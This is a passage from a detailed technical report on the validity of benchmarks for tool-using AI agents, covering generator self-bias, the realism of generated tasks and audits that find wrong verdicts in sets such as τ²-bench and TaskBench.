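The models' poor command of the languages seems to explain much of the writing bias. They relied on a few familiar patterns, and 22% of Gemini's texts contained long runs of repeated phrases. Gemini was somewhat better than the other models at cleaning up this repetition when it translated its own texts.

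The bias was much weaker when the models wrote in English. For translation from English into Bemba and Aymara, every model's self-bias was between −0.15 and 0.15. The group also had the models write and judge general chatbot questions. With English questions, the bias was −0.018 for Gemini, 0.005 for Claude and −0.205 for GPT.

### What this means for tool plans

Most of the tool requests discussed so far are in English, so familiar wording probably gives the generator only a small advantage. The choice of topics may matter more, especially if a model writes the request and the plan together. Xu and colleagues found that texts were easier to translate when the model writing them had to translate them at the same time. On MetricX-QE, where lower is better, the average score for Gemini's Bemba texts fell from 8.49 to 2.73. The models apparently avoided sentences they couldn't translate well.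 In TaskBench, GPT-4 wrote each request and its plan in one response, so it could have avoided requests that were hard for it to plan.

The danger from wrong labels depends on how much of the plan the generator decides. If the generator writes a request and then solves it, it faces the same problem again when tested, and r could be high. TaskBench drew tools at random, and GPT-4 had to find them when tested, so it had less opportunity to repeat its own choices.

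Even correct reference plans can favour the generator. Suppose 30% of requests have two equally good plans, and the answer key accepts only the one the generator usually picks. If the generator picks that plan 70% of the time and a rival picks it 50% of the time, the generator gains another 6 points (0.30 × 0.2). Strict matching of free text has the same effect, because the generator is more likely than its rivals to describe a picture in the words it used in the answer key.

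#### GPT-4's lead on TaskBench

GPT-4 had the best overall score in each of TaskBench's three domains for choosing tools, linking them and filling in arguments. These are its leads over the best model from another company, in F1 points:

| | Tools | Links | Argument values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2.5 | 11.2 | 12.3 |
| Multimedia | 9.4 | 16.3 | 17.5 |
| Everyday services | 3.4 | 5.2 | 6.4 |

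These leads don't prove favouritism, because GPT-4 was also widely considered the strongest of the models tested, and we would expect the strongest model to win a fair test. *Play Favorites* (2025) makes a similar point about models that judge their own answers. A model's high mark for its own work may look like bias when the other answers are just worse, so researchers need an independent measure of quality.

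The table gives some reason to think that much of GPT-4's lead was real. In each domain, its lead was only about one point larger on argument values, which it wrote, than on links, which came from the random draw. If GPT-4 had won mainly by repeating its own labels, that difference should have been much larger. However, the two measures aren't strictly comparable, because a model that picks the wrong tool usually loses marks on both.

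GPT-4 could also have influenced the link scores indirectly, by wording the requests and checking its own items. If it tended to reject plans that it rated as unnatural, the remaining ones would suit it better. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) took its 201 tasks from a single model, DeepSeek-Chat, and validated them with trial runs by agents. Trial runs can introduce a similar bias if they remove the tasks that a particular model fails.

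Shen and colleagues examined 148 TaskBench items and found faults in 18, or 12%. With the values of r and s used earlier, that error rate would produce a false gap of about 7 points. The true effect is probably smaller, because some of the faults were in the requests, and because F1 gives partial credit, so one wrong argument changes the score less than under exact matching. But even a false gap of a few points would cast doubt on GPT-4's 2.5-point lead in choosing Hugging Face tools.

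Another TaskBench measure compares each candidate's description of the steps in its plan with GPT-4's own description, counting the words that appear in the same order in both. In an experiment with the everyday services, GPT-4 scored 79.3 and the next-best model scored 59.1 when the prompt contained no examples. With two worked examples in the prompt, the scores were 91.7 and 90.2. The examples may have taught the other models GPT-4's style, but they also made those models better at choosing tools, so style may not fully explain the narrower gap.

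### An experiment that could separate skill from favouritism

To separate the two, several models should each write a test, and all of them should take every test. People should write one as well. Here are invented results for two models:

| | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test written by A | 80% | 68% | 12 points |
| Test written by B | 66% | 66% | 0 points |
| Test written by people | 73% | 67% | 6 points |

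A leads by 12 points in the first row, but the second row shows that its lead depends on which model wrote the test. The average self-bias is half the difference between the two leads, or 6 points.

The human-written test shows how much each model contributes to this bias. Here each model gains 6 points on its own test. If A had led by 9 points on the human-written test, A's self-bias would be 3 points and B's would be 9. Human-written items can also reveal a bias that all the generators share. The items should be new and unpublished, to avoid the contamination that Yuan and colleagues found.

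All the models that write tests should work with the same tools and, in a plan-first test, the same tool sequences. Checking the final state would remove the need for a judge model. To find out which route matters most, the researchers could have one model write the requests and another write the plans. They should also include a second model from each family, since a test may favour models from the same family as the model that wrote it.

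The experiment would need a lot of tasks. Suppose two models get different results on 30% of tasks. With 100 tasks from each author, the 95% margin of error on the average self-bias is almost 8 points, so the experiment could easily miss a 6-point bias. About 640 tasks from each author would reduce the margin to 3 points.

No published study of tool use appears to meet all these conditions. The closest is an experiment in *MM-ToolSandBox*, a test of agents that use tools and images. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the original tasks, and the team had GPT-5.4 write 100 new ones from the same outlines. The candidates ranked similarly on both sets, with a correlation of 0.80.

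| Candidate | Success on Gemini's 100 tasks | Success on GPT-5.4's 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 52% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39% | 31% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 35% | 26% |

*MM-ToolSandBox* concludes that the generator's family has no advantage, partly because GPT-5.4 did worse on the tasks it wrote. That drop isn't sufficient evidence by itself, because a model can fail most of a test it wrote and still benefit from self-bias if its rivals lose more marks than they should. The better evidence is that GPT-5.4's score fell by 8 points and each Claude model's by 9, so GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing relative to them.

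This result counts against a very large self-bias, but with 100 tasks in each set, the margin of error on such a comparison is roughly 15 points. Both sets used outlines from Gemini's version of the test, so the experiment couldn't detect an advantage from GPT-5.4's choice of topics. It also didn't compare either model-written set with tasks written by people.

*AgentSynth* (2025), which generates tasks for agents that operate a computer, tried GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 as generators. GPT-5.1 beat GPT-4.1 on every set, but all these models come from OpenAI, so the comparison can't show whether a test favours the family of the model that wrote it.

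In *SynAE*, Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026) compared real and synthetic sets of tool calls. They found that the ranking of three small candidates stayed largely the same even when the patterns of tool use changed, and attributed this to the larger models' greater ability. However, the largest candidate, Llama-3.1-8B, had also written the reference tool calls for the synthetic sets, so skill and self-bias would both have helped it, as with GPT-4 on TaskBench.

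Outside tool use, *Sci2Pol* (2025) tested models on turning scientific papers into policy briefs. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both scored 10 to 12 points lower when the prompts came from DeepSeek-R1 instead of OpenAI's o3. GPT-4o therefore had at most a small advantage on prompts written by another OpenAI model. This shows that self-bias isn't inevitable, though the comparison covered only one pair of models on one task.

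### Ways to reduce self-bias

Having a program write the labels removes most of the risk from the generator's planning mistakes. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025) goes further than m&m's by keeping any model's opinion of a good plan out of the answer key. Its software generates a set of interdependent functions, and the model being tested must work out which to call, and in what order, to find a particular value. In m&m's, GPT-4 could still leave a step out of a request, but there is no particular reason to expect it to restore that step when tested, so this error gives it little advantage.

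If a model has to write the labels, a model from another company can check them. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to write questions and Claude Opus 4.6 to verify them, because two models from the same model family might share weaknesses. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, adds a critic from another family that searches for counterexamples to the claim that the agent should not act.

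Such a check should lower e, since the second model will catch some of the first one's mistakes. But both models missed the errors that remain, and both may repeat them when tested, so the test could favour these two models over all others. Human reviewers don't fully solve this problem, because they tend to approve plausible errors.

#### Combining several generators

Yuan and colleagues combined several remedies. The generators first pooled their lists of topics. A randomly chosen generator then rewrote each question (cross-paraphrasing). The model that first wrote the question received the other models' answers and reasoning, then chose again which answer to mark correct (label calibration). Finally, the researchers combined the tests, giving more weight to those whose results agreed with the combined results.

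The table shows the average self-bias after each change, along with the correlation between models' scores on the generated test and on the human-written one:

| Method | Self-bias, mathematics | Correlation, mathematics | Self-bias, language | Correlation, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One generator, no remedy | 0.121 | 0.786 | 0.080 | 0.682 |
| Pooled topics only | 0.118 | 0.789 | 0.075 | 0.691 |
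| Cross-paraphrasing only | 0.107 | 0.795 | 0.076 | 0.684 |
| Label calibration only | 0.111 | 0.830 | 0.058 | 0.706 |
| All three | 0.100 | 0.837 | 0.052 | 0.715 |
| All three, with the tests combined equally | 0.022 | 0.922 | 0.008 | 0.795 |
| All three, with the tests combined by weight | 0.014 | 0.939 | 0.001 | 0.834 |

The full procedure raised the average correlation from 0.655 to 0.833 across three subjects and two ways of generating questions. Of the three single remedies, label calibration improved the correlation most, but combining the tests improved it far more than all three remedies together.

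Much of this effect is dilution. If five models each write a fifth of the items, each benefits from its own labels on only a fifth of the test. The 6-point false gap calculated earlier would shrink to 1.2 points against a rival that wrote nothing, and it would disappear between two contributors with equal self-bias. In mathematics, the self-bias of an equally weighted combination fell from 0.031 with three generators to 0.008 with seven.

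The weights improved the results a little further, but they favour tests that agree with the majority, so if most of the generators share a bias, the procedure will treat it as correct. Calibration also left most of the wrong labels in place. The share of labels that o3-mini judged correct rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%. The full procedure used about 30% more tokens, the units of text by which developers usually charge for using a model.

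All these experiments used multiple-choice questions, which make it easy to see whether two models agree. Two tool-use plans can look different and both work, so label calibration would probably require running them. Paraphrasing is also riskier for tool use, because a small change to a date or file name can make the reference plan wrong.

Xu and colleagues suggest an easier precaution, which is to generate four times as many texts as needed and keep the most varied quarter. When an independent program did the scoring, GPT's bias was −0.296 with the most repetitive quarter and −0.195 with the most varied. Claude's went from −0.205 to 0.045, which is close to zero. When the models judged their own tests, the choice of quarter made no significant difference for GPT.

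If several models wrote a test and each item is labelled with the model that wrote it, testers can also compare any two models using only the items that neither wrote. This removes their direct self-bias without changing the test, but it leaves fewer items for each comparison and may still include items written by closely related models.

#### Large differences between models

Xu and colleagues had their three leading models write and judge tests for three weaker open models. All three ranked Gemma 3 27B first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 32B third, and the group concludes that such tests remain reliable when the quality gap between models is large. None of the weaker models had written a test, so the experiment shows that the leading models agreed on how to rank other models. It doesn't show that a large gap would overcome a model's bias towards itself.

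The formula supports the same conclusion for the model that wrote the test, as far as wrong labels are concerned. The false gap can't exceed e, even if that model repeats every wrong label and the other model repeats none. With Hugging Face tools, GPT-4 led Llama-2-13B by 33 points in tool F1, far more than a 12% error rate could explain. GPT-4 led Claude 2 by 2.5 points, and a test written by Claude 2 might have reversed that lead.

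## Do generated tasks resemble the tasks agents are given in use?

A test set can have correct reference plans and favour no model, yet consist of requests that nobody would make. An agent's score on it would then be a poor predictor of how well the agent handles real requests. TaskBench, m&m's and TASTE didn't draw their tasks from records of what users ask. The mix of tasks in a test set can change an agent's score by tens of points.

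### Correct plans for odd requests

Experts who rated 50 samples for Shen and colleagues gave nearly the same alignment scores, from 3.62 to 3.66 out of 5, for every method GPT-4 used to write requests. Their naturalness scores varied much more, from 3.89 when GPT-4 worked from linked tools to 2.18 when it chose the tools itself. A plan that fits its request is therefore very weak evidence that anyone would make the request.

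The naturalness ratings may partly reflect complexity. In the paper's side-by-side example, the request written with the links comes from a user who wants music they recorded turned into a picture, merged with another image, recoloured and searched for text. Under the lowest-rated method, a user wants to colour a black-and-white image of an old newspaper, restyle it as a modern one and extract the text. Many readers would find the newspaper request more natural. One example doesn't show that the average ratings are wrong, but the experts discussed sample cases with the researchers beforehand, which may have taught them to favour elaborate requests.

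Some published errors are plainly unrealistic. In one item that the group calls impractical, the user quotes a comment that praises a training video and asks for it to be sped up. The agent must analyse the comment's sentiment, expand its text, find the video and change its speed. In another item, classed as incomplete, the user asks for a summary of "a long text" but doesn't supply it. Real users do forget attachments, so removing every such item makes a test less like real use, as does removing every ambiguous one.

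### The mix of tasks affects the score

Sampling rules limit which requests can appear. Every plan in m&m's is a chain of one to three tools, so no task needs ten steps. No plan branches on a tool's result, so a request like "search Wikipedia if the classifier is confident, otherwise ask for a clearer photo" cannot appear. Image-generation tasks dominated the set until Ma and colleagues removed some of them.

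Even when a set includes every kind of task, the proportions matter. Results that Shen and colleagues published for GPT-4 on 6,281 items show how much. GPT-4 chose exactly the right tools and links in the following share of cases:

| Tools needed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 96.2% | 84.5% | 60.4% | 54.4% | 41.6% | 39.3% | 25.0% |

The overall score is a weighted average:

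```
overall score = sum over lengths of
                (share of items with that length × success at that length)
```

GPT-4 scores 67% on those items, a third of which need only one tool, but a different mix of tasks would change its score even if its ability stayed the same. If 80% of users' requests needed one tool, 15% needed two and 5% needed three, it would score about 93%. If the requests were split equally between those needing three, four and five tools, it would score 52%.

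### More varied tool combinations

Keren and colleagues tried to improve the mix by measuring coverage, which they define through the sequences of tools in the reference plans. A set has good coverage if its tasks need structurally different sequences instead of many near-copies. They compared their generated tasks with the corrected version of τ²-bench. These are the figures for the 50 airline tasks in each set:

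| | Existing tasks | Generated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of reference calls | 2.8 | 11.4 |
| Distinct tool sequences | 30 | 50 |
| Distinct stretches of three tools | 24 | 333 |
| Type-token ratio | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Average weighted edit distance between tasks | 3.8 | 8.4 |
| Evenness of tool use (1 = all tools equally common) | 0.68 | 0.92 |

The type-token ratio is the number of distinct stretches of consecutive tools divided by the total number of stretches. For example, the sequence A, B, C, A, B contains four pairs, of which three are distinct because A, B occurs twice, so the ratio for pairs is 0.75. The table gives the average over stretches of two to six tools.

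Part of the gain in edit distance comes from length, since two long sequences can differ in more places than two short ones. The existing reference plans also leave out some calls that agents make in practice. When the group compared the shortest successful runs instead, the average length was 4.7 calls for the existing tasks and 10.6 for the new ones, and the rise in edit distance shrank from 124% to about 60%. The type-token ratio still rose from 0.43 to 0.80, so the new tasks do require more varied combinations of calls.

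Keren and colleagues also say that tasks should reflect common patterns of tool use, but none of these measures tests that. An airline's customers probably change flights far more often than they ask for a list of airports. A set that uses every tool about equally often could therefore be less realistic than the uneven set it replaces. The clustering step has a similar effect, because it takes one task from each group of similar sequences, regardless of the group's size.

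#### What a model considers plausible

Gemini 3 Flash filtered out implausible sequences. Its instructions were to judge whether a realistic scenario could produce each sequence, with the note that "uncommon is fine". A model can judge whether a scenario makes sense without knowing how often it happens. The choice of tasks therefore has plausibility bias, because the filter can remove absurd tasks but can't make the proportions of the rest match real use.

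The filter can also reject realistic tasks. One rule excludes any sequence in which the same call occurs three times in a row. But an agent might need to make the same lookup call for each of three bookings to tell a customer which is the cheapest.

### Why Gemini 3 Flash's score fell

The reported fall in Gemini 3 Flash's score, from 0.82–0.94 on the existing tasks to 0.28–0.61 on the generated ones, mixes two measures. The 0.28 is a pass^3 score, the probability of succeeding on all three of three attempts. The single-attempt scores are as follows, with either Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2 playing the customer:

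| Domain | Existing, Gemini as customer | Generated, Gemini as customer | Existing, GPT-5.2 as customer | Generated, GPT-5.2 as customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Retail | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Telecom | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.61 |

The fall is still large, but not for every model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only 11% to 19% of its original scores. On the existing airline tasks it had tied with Gemini 3 Flash at 0.72, and on the new ones it scored 0.64.

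Impossible tasks can explain very little of this. Of the 278 tasks, 263 were each solved by at least one pairing of agent and simulated customer. Keren and colleagues examined the other 15 by hand, judged them all valid, and attributed the failures to the agents. An agent might still be marked down for a defensible choice on a task that another agent solved, and the hand check didn't cover the 263 solved tasks.

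Even if the tasks are mostly valid, the group's own experiments suggest that their difficulty comes from rewriting them to be harder, rather than from new tool combinations. In airline and retail, success rates were 36% to 55% lower on Gemini 3 Pro's harder versions than on the cooperative ones. They were 16% to 37% lower on GPT-5.2's versions, and the group chose Gemini because its versions were harder. The reference calls are identical before and after rewriting, so greater variety of tools can't account for these falls. The falls are about as large as Gemini 3 Flash's whole loss of 50% to 53% in those two domains with the same simulated customer.

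The same pattern appears in the group's smaller experiment on AppWorld:

| Agent | Original tasks | Generated tasks | Generated tasks after hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5% | 86% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 84% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.2% | 84% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 41.7% | 84% | 54% |

Before hardening, the generated tasks were no harder than the originals for three of the four agents, and about equally easy for all four. The results come from single runs and only 24 original tasks, so small differences mean little. But DeepSeek-3.1 scored twice as high on the generated tasks as on the originals, which suggests that the new tool sequences alone didn't make the tasks difficult.

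In the customer-service domains, agents scored 13 to 20 points lower on long tasks than on short ones. The need to plan more steps could explain this, but the rewriting prompt also specifies more tricks for longer tasks. A task with three to five calls gets two or three tricks, and a task with eleven or more calls gets five to seven, so the comparison can't separate the effect of more steps from the effect of more tricks.

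#### Difficult customers and contrived errands

Whether the tasks are realistic thus depends largely on the customers. Keren and colleagues defend the rewriting by saying that real requests are ambiguous, changeable and "sometimes adversarial", but their prompt requires at least one trick for every call that changes the database. In the harder version of one retail task, the customer claims an elite status, insists on paying with an account she hasn't registered, points the agent to the wrong order and withholds her apartment number. Some customers do such things, but it would be unusual for nearly all of a shop's customers to do them.

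Other tasks are more believable. In one telecom task, a man's phone has no service. He thinks he has paid his bill, but accepts that he hasn't when he sees the records. He then pays $85 and restarts the phone.

The reference calls can also make a task contrived, because the prompt for writing tasks requires a scenario in which the agent must make every call in the given order to finish. Agents still found shortcuts. In retail, the reference plans average 10.7 calls and the shortest successful runs average 9.2, even though the second average counts the full reference plan for any task that no agent solved.

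The choice of model to simulate the customer also matters. When GPT-5.2 played the customer instead of Gemini, Gemini 3 Flash's score on the generated airline tasks rose from 0.34 to 0.56. The written tasks were the same, so the customer's behaviour probably accounts for much of the difference, although with 50 tasks some of it could be chance. We don't know which simulation is closer to a real caller. The tasks are therefore good evidence of how agents cope with difficult customers, but weaker evidence of how often they would fail in ordinary use.

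### Starting with requests that people wrote

Some test sets begin with people's requests instead of tool sequences. *GTA* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) contains 229 requests written by people, with real images and 14 working tools. The requests describe what the user wants, and the agent has to work out which tools it needs. GPT-4 completed fewer than half of the tasks, and most other models of the time completed fewer than a quarter. In TRAJECT-Bench, this indirect style roughly halved the best models' exact-match scores. But GTA is small, and its requests came from people writing for a given collection of tools rather than from users with a problem to solve.

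UltraTool, introduced in *Planning, Creation, Usage* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), combines the two approaches. Experts from more than 20 fields supplied requests, and GPT-4 then made them more varied and complex. The requests are therefore based on real work, but the additions still depend on a model's predictions of what people might want.

The Agent Planning Benchmark contains examples of such additions. Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 expand requests from GTA and three other sets. In one GTA request, a diner wants to know what the beer on the table costs according to the menu, which takes five steps. Claude's version adds a service charge, sales tax, a three-way split, a check for discounts, the beer brand's country of origin and an itemised receipt, and takes 11 steps. In another case, a user planning a rooftop dinner originally wanted the sunset time and the weather.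 The expanded request adds air quality, the sun's position, a risk assessment and a PDF report.

Each addition makes sense by itself, but few diners would want them all at once. Claude's instructions required a request complex enough to need new tools, so Claude added to the request to justify the plan, as happens in plan-first generation.

#### Plan lengths in real traffic

Sun and colleagues also included 370 tasks from real traffic on a public agent platform, which they didn't expand. We can compare the lengths of those tasks with the 639 that Claude expanded:

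| | Real traffic | Expanded by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps | 13.4 | 12.0 |
| 1 to 10 steps | 46% | 35% |
| 11 to 20 steps | 37% | 62% |
| More than 20 steps | 17% | 3% |

Generated and real tasks are close in average length, but the real tasks vary much more. They include more short tasks and over five times the share of very long ones. A test of medium-length tasks could therefore miss failures that occur only on the longest tasks.

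The real tasks are also an imperfect standard. The group removed private information and kept only tasks that passed its checks for errors and solvability, so the sample probably contains fewer confused or impossible requests than the platform receives. Its published examples of real tasks are office work, such as researching a subject and writing a report or making slides.

### Irrelevant tools, broken tools and impossible requests

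Agents in use often have tools they don't need, and some requests can't be fulfilled. Sun and colleagues deliberately created such conditions in their 4,209 cases, which include 1,500 with irrelevant tools, 300 with a broken tool and 400 that the agent should refuse or question. The results below are for models from 2024 and 2025.

When two to ten irrelevant tools were added, GPT-5's share of correct whole plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 79.3% to 67.0%. When the models only had to choose the next steps, GPT-5 lost 6.7 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 0.9. Long plans offer more chances to pick a wrong tool, but the scoring rule exaggerates the damage because it marks a plan wrong for any use of an added tool, even a harmless one. In a published example, GPT-5 planned a study of an invasive fish and included an unnecessary look-up of the species' classification.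 That call dropped its score from 1 to 0, though a real user might have noticed only a short delay.

In the broken-tool cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash switched to the working substitute 44% of the time and retried the broken tool 24% of the time. The test counts a retry as a failure, but in practice retrying is often sensible because many web services fail only briefly.

The impossible requests come in four kinds, with 100 of each. The table shows how often each model recognised the problem:

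| Model | Conflicting conditions | Missing information | Missing tool | Missing image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 40% | 75% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65% | 43% | 65% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 19% | 16% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 39% | 30% | 64% |

Missing information is probably the most common of these problems in ordinary use, and no model in this table detected it even half the time. In one request, the user asks the agent to send a text to an email address that the user "mentioned during our phone call this morning". A test with only complete requests would not reveal this weakness.

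Many of the other impossible requests are artificial. To create conflicting conditions, a model added sentences that few users would write, such as a rule that a named verification service must approve the action, followed by the news that the service is down. An agent that refused everything would score 100% on these 400 cases, so the results mean little without the scores on solvable tasks. The designers again chose the proportions, and real users don't necessarily send as many requests with a missing image as with missing information.

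### Comparing a test with records of use

A team can check realism directly by comparing a test set with logs from the service where the agent will work. It could draw a random sample of logged requests and have people label the requests and the test items in the same way.

| Feature | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Tool frequency | The share of tasks that need each tool and each common pair of tools |
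| Plan length | The whole distribution, including the longest tasks |
| Missing information | The share of requests that lack something the agent needs |
| Ambiguity | The share that two people, reading separately, interpret differently |

One measure of the gap between real and expanded tasks is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares in each length band. In the Agent Planning Benchmark, the shares in the three bands differ by about 11, 25 and 14 percentage points, so about 25% of the expanded tasks would have to move to another band to match the real ones.

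A team can correct for a gap like this without new items if it weights each band's score by that band's share of the logs, as in the GPT-4 calculation above. This works only if the test has enough items in each band. Only 20 of Claude's 639 expanded tasks have more than 20 steps, too few for a precise score on a band that makes up 17% of real tasks. Weighting also can't fix unnatural wording. To test for that, the team could mix real and generated requests and ask people to tell them apart. If people succeed much more than half the time, the team can ask which features they relied on and fix those.

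Usage logs are also biased. Users soon stop asking for things that an agent does badly, so the hardest requests may be missing. The recorded tool calls are the ones the old agent made, which may not be the ones the task needed. It is therefore better to have people read each request and label the tools and steps it needs than to count the agent's calls.

The stable ranking in SynAE suggests that an unrealistic mix of tasks doesn't always change which model comes first, so a team that only wants to choose between models of very different ability may not need a close match. A close match matters much more for predicting how often an agent will fail. Rare situations, such as hostile customers, can still deserve extra test items if failure would be serious, but their results should have a separate score so that they don't distort the estimated failure rate in ordinary use.

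## How can a finished test set be checked for errors?

Running a test set reveals faults that nobody can see by reading its items. Testers can run the reference plans, the tools and an agent that does nothing, and then have experts read complete trajectories. Researchers who read trajectories from four popular sets found wrong verdicts on 10% to 30% of tasks. Others found faults in half the tasks of one human-written set.

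*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions for trusting a score. The first, task validity, means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the skill being tested. A request to change a booking that isn't in the database fails this condition, because even a skilled agent can't complete it. The second, outcome validity, means that the scorer passes an agent if and only if it did the task, so a scorer that passes an agent for booking the wrong flight fails. The group turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular test sets. Seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity.

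### Run an agent that does nothing

Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns only empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. An agent built on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks.

The empty agent does well because many of the airline's customers ask for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The right response to these requests leaves the database unchanged, and an agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged.

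Tasks that require no change can also inflate a working agent's score. If 38% of a 50-task set requires no change, an agent that passes 25 tasks could have passed all 19 of those and only 6 of the 31 that do require one. Separate scores for the two groups would show this. The scorer could also require the agent to look up the booking and give the customer the right reason.

Another trivial agent, which prints the whole database, passes the tasks that only check whether the reply contains certain text from the database. These are about 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks. A judge model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In WebArena, a test of web browsing, the judge accepted empty replies to tasks whose correct answer was "N/A". On a plan-matching test such as m&m's, an empty plan scores 0, so a more useful trivial agent would give the most common sequence of tools for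 every request.

### Run the reference plan, then a solver with hints

Each reference plan should pass its own test. If it fails, there is a fault in the plan, the data, the tools or the scorer. Passing a final-state check shows only that the calls run, because the same plan produced the target state. A reference plan that books the wrong flight would still pass, since the target state would contain the same wrong booking.

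*τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) checked its 580 generated tasks, which involve emotional customers, by replaying the reference plans, using a model to judge unclear cases, and reviewing every task by hand. The manual review found 101 tasks (17%) that needed correction.

A replay also can't show whether the customer gives the agent enough information, because the reference plan already contains every booking number. Keren and colleagues therefore had a solver attempt each TASTE task by talking to the simulated customer. The solver received the reference calls as hints, in random order and with some arguments blanked out, for example `send_certificate(user_id=????, amount=???)`.

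To measure how well this solver detects faults, the group ran it on existing τ²-bench tasks. The labels marking each task as sound or faulty came from τ-Bench Verified, a corrected set that *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon, 2025) introduced. In the airline domain, every task the solver completed was sound, but it completed only 75% of the sound tasks. In retail, 97% of the tasks it completed were sound, and it completed 83% of the sound tasks. The retail set had 77 sound and 9 faulty tasks, so the solver completed about 2 of the faulty ones.

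The 97% figure is high partly because few of the tasks were faulty. If half of a newly generated batch were faulty and the solver behaved the same way, only about 79% of the tasks it completed would be sound. The labels are also uncertain. Keren's group counted 8 of the 50 airline tasks as faulty, while Cuadron's group lists corrections to 24 airline reference plans, though the two groups may have started from different versions of the tasks. If some of the tasks labeled sound were faulty, the solver is less reliable than it looks.

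A solver's success proves that an agent can reach the target state with the available tools, data and customer, but the target may still be wrong. Hints can hide such an error by leading the solver to the wrong target. One of τ-bench's original reference plans sends a $150 certificate to a passenger with a delayed flight, although the airline's rules allow this only after the passenger changes or cancels the booking. A solver that sees `send_certificate` among its hints may well send the certificate too. Success also doesn't rule out other correct end states that the scorer would reject.

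A solver may fail a task because the task is impossible, because the solver is too weak, or because the simulated customer strayed from the instructions. Discarding every failed task would therefore remove sound tasks too, so it is better to have a person attempt the unsolved ones. For *τ-Emotion-Bench*, a person operated the tools and completed selected tasks that every model had failed in every trial.

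### Have experts read whole trajectories

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, July 2026) audited four popular test sets. Three experts read the requests, tool calls, tool replies, state changes and final answers, and decided whether the agent had done what the user wanted. They disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of 496 tasks (18.5%).

| Test set | How it scores | Tasks read | Wrong verdicts |
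|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench retail | Database state and text checks | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | Model judges the claims in the answer | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| BFCL v4 | Compares calls and simulated state | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | Model judges the whole run | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

The group ran only one agent on each set, so the rates might differ for other agents. Both kinds of scoring produced errors. In BFCL, for instance, a stray punctuation mark or a difference in an irrelevant field could make a good run count as a failure.

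Eight of the 11 wrong verdicts in τ²-bench failed good work. In one case, a customer cancelled two flight bookings and asked what the other upcoming flights cost in total. The two remaining bookings cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. All five expected tool calls matched and the database was right, but the scorer searched the reply for "1628", a total that included flights the customer was cancelling. (The paper files this case under retail.)

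The other three passed bad work. In one, a customer asked to return two orders and the agent transferred the customer to a human without returning anything. The expected database was also unchanged, so the agent passed. The correct outcome in such cases can be debatable, however. For a retail task with a similar outline, Cuadron and colleagues deleted a return from the reference plan and kept only the transfer to a human.

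Vaghasiya and colleagues are also promoting their own test set, Tool-Veritas. They report that its verdicts agreed with experts' in 401 of 420 cases (95.5%). That result is from different tasks and a different mix of models, so it doesn't show that Tool-Veritas would have scored the audited tasks more accurately.

#### Failures of computer-use agents

Test sets for agents that operate websites and desktop software have similar scoring problems. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 runs that five test sets had marked as failures. They concluded that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the runs the agent had done the task, and in 4.7% the task was broken, such as one that asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

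The rate of wrong failures ranged from 0% to 21.7%. AssistantBench, which uses the live web, had five broken tasks among 23 runs, from causes such as search errors and bot-blocking tests. The group found no wrong verdicts in 24 runs from WorkArena, where programs check the records and fields of a business application. With so few runs, WorkArena's true rate could be as high as about 12%.

If 15.3% of failures are wrong and all passes are right, an agent that scored 60% should have scored about 66%. But Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so they couldn't tell from their audit how many passes were wrong. Two models labelled every run, and people reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed. Nobody would have noticed an error that both models made on the other 46.

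#### Where to look first

The experts can use suspicious scores to find faulty tasks. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for airline tasks in τ-bench that agents passed less than 5% of the time, and tasks that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. They used these patterns to write instructions for two judge models, then checked every task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the reference plan broke the airline's rules. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading, such as a tool that changed the price of a cabin upgrade but not the cabin.

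The group then removed the faulty tasks and recalculated pass^5 (success on all five attempts). The average across 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Since half the tasks remained, the average on the removed half must have been about 1.6%. Part of this difference comes from the method, because the search for faulty tasks began with those that almost every agent failed.

Cuadron's group had already audited the same 50 tasks, but Kirgis and colleagues learned of this only after finishing their own analysis. That allows a comparison:

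| Auditor | Tasks flagged | Also flagged by Kirgis's group |
|---|---|---|
| Cuadron's group | 24 | 20 |
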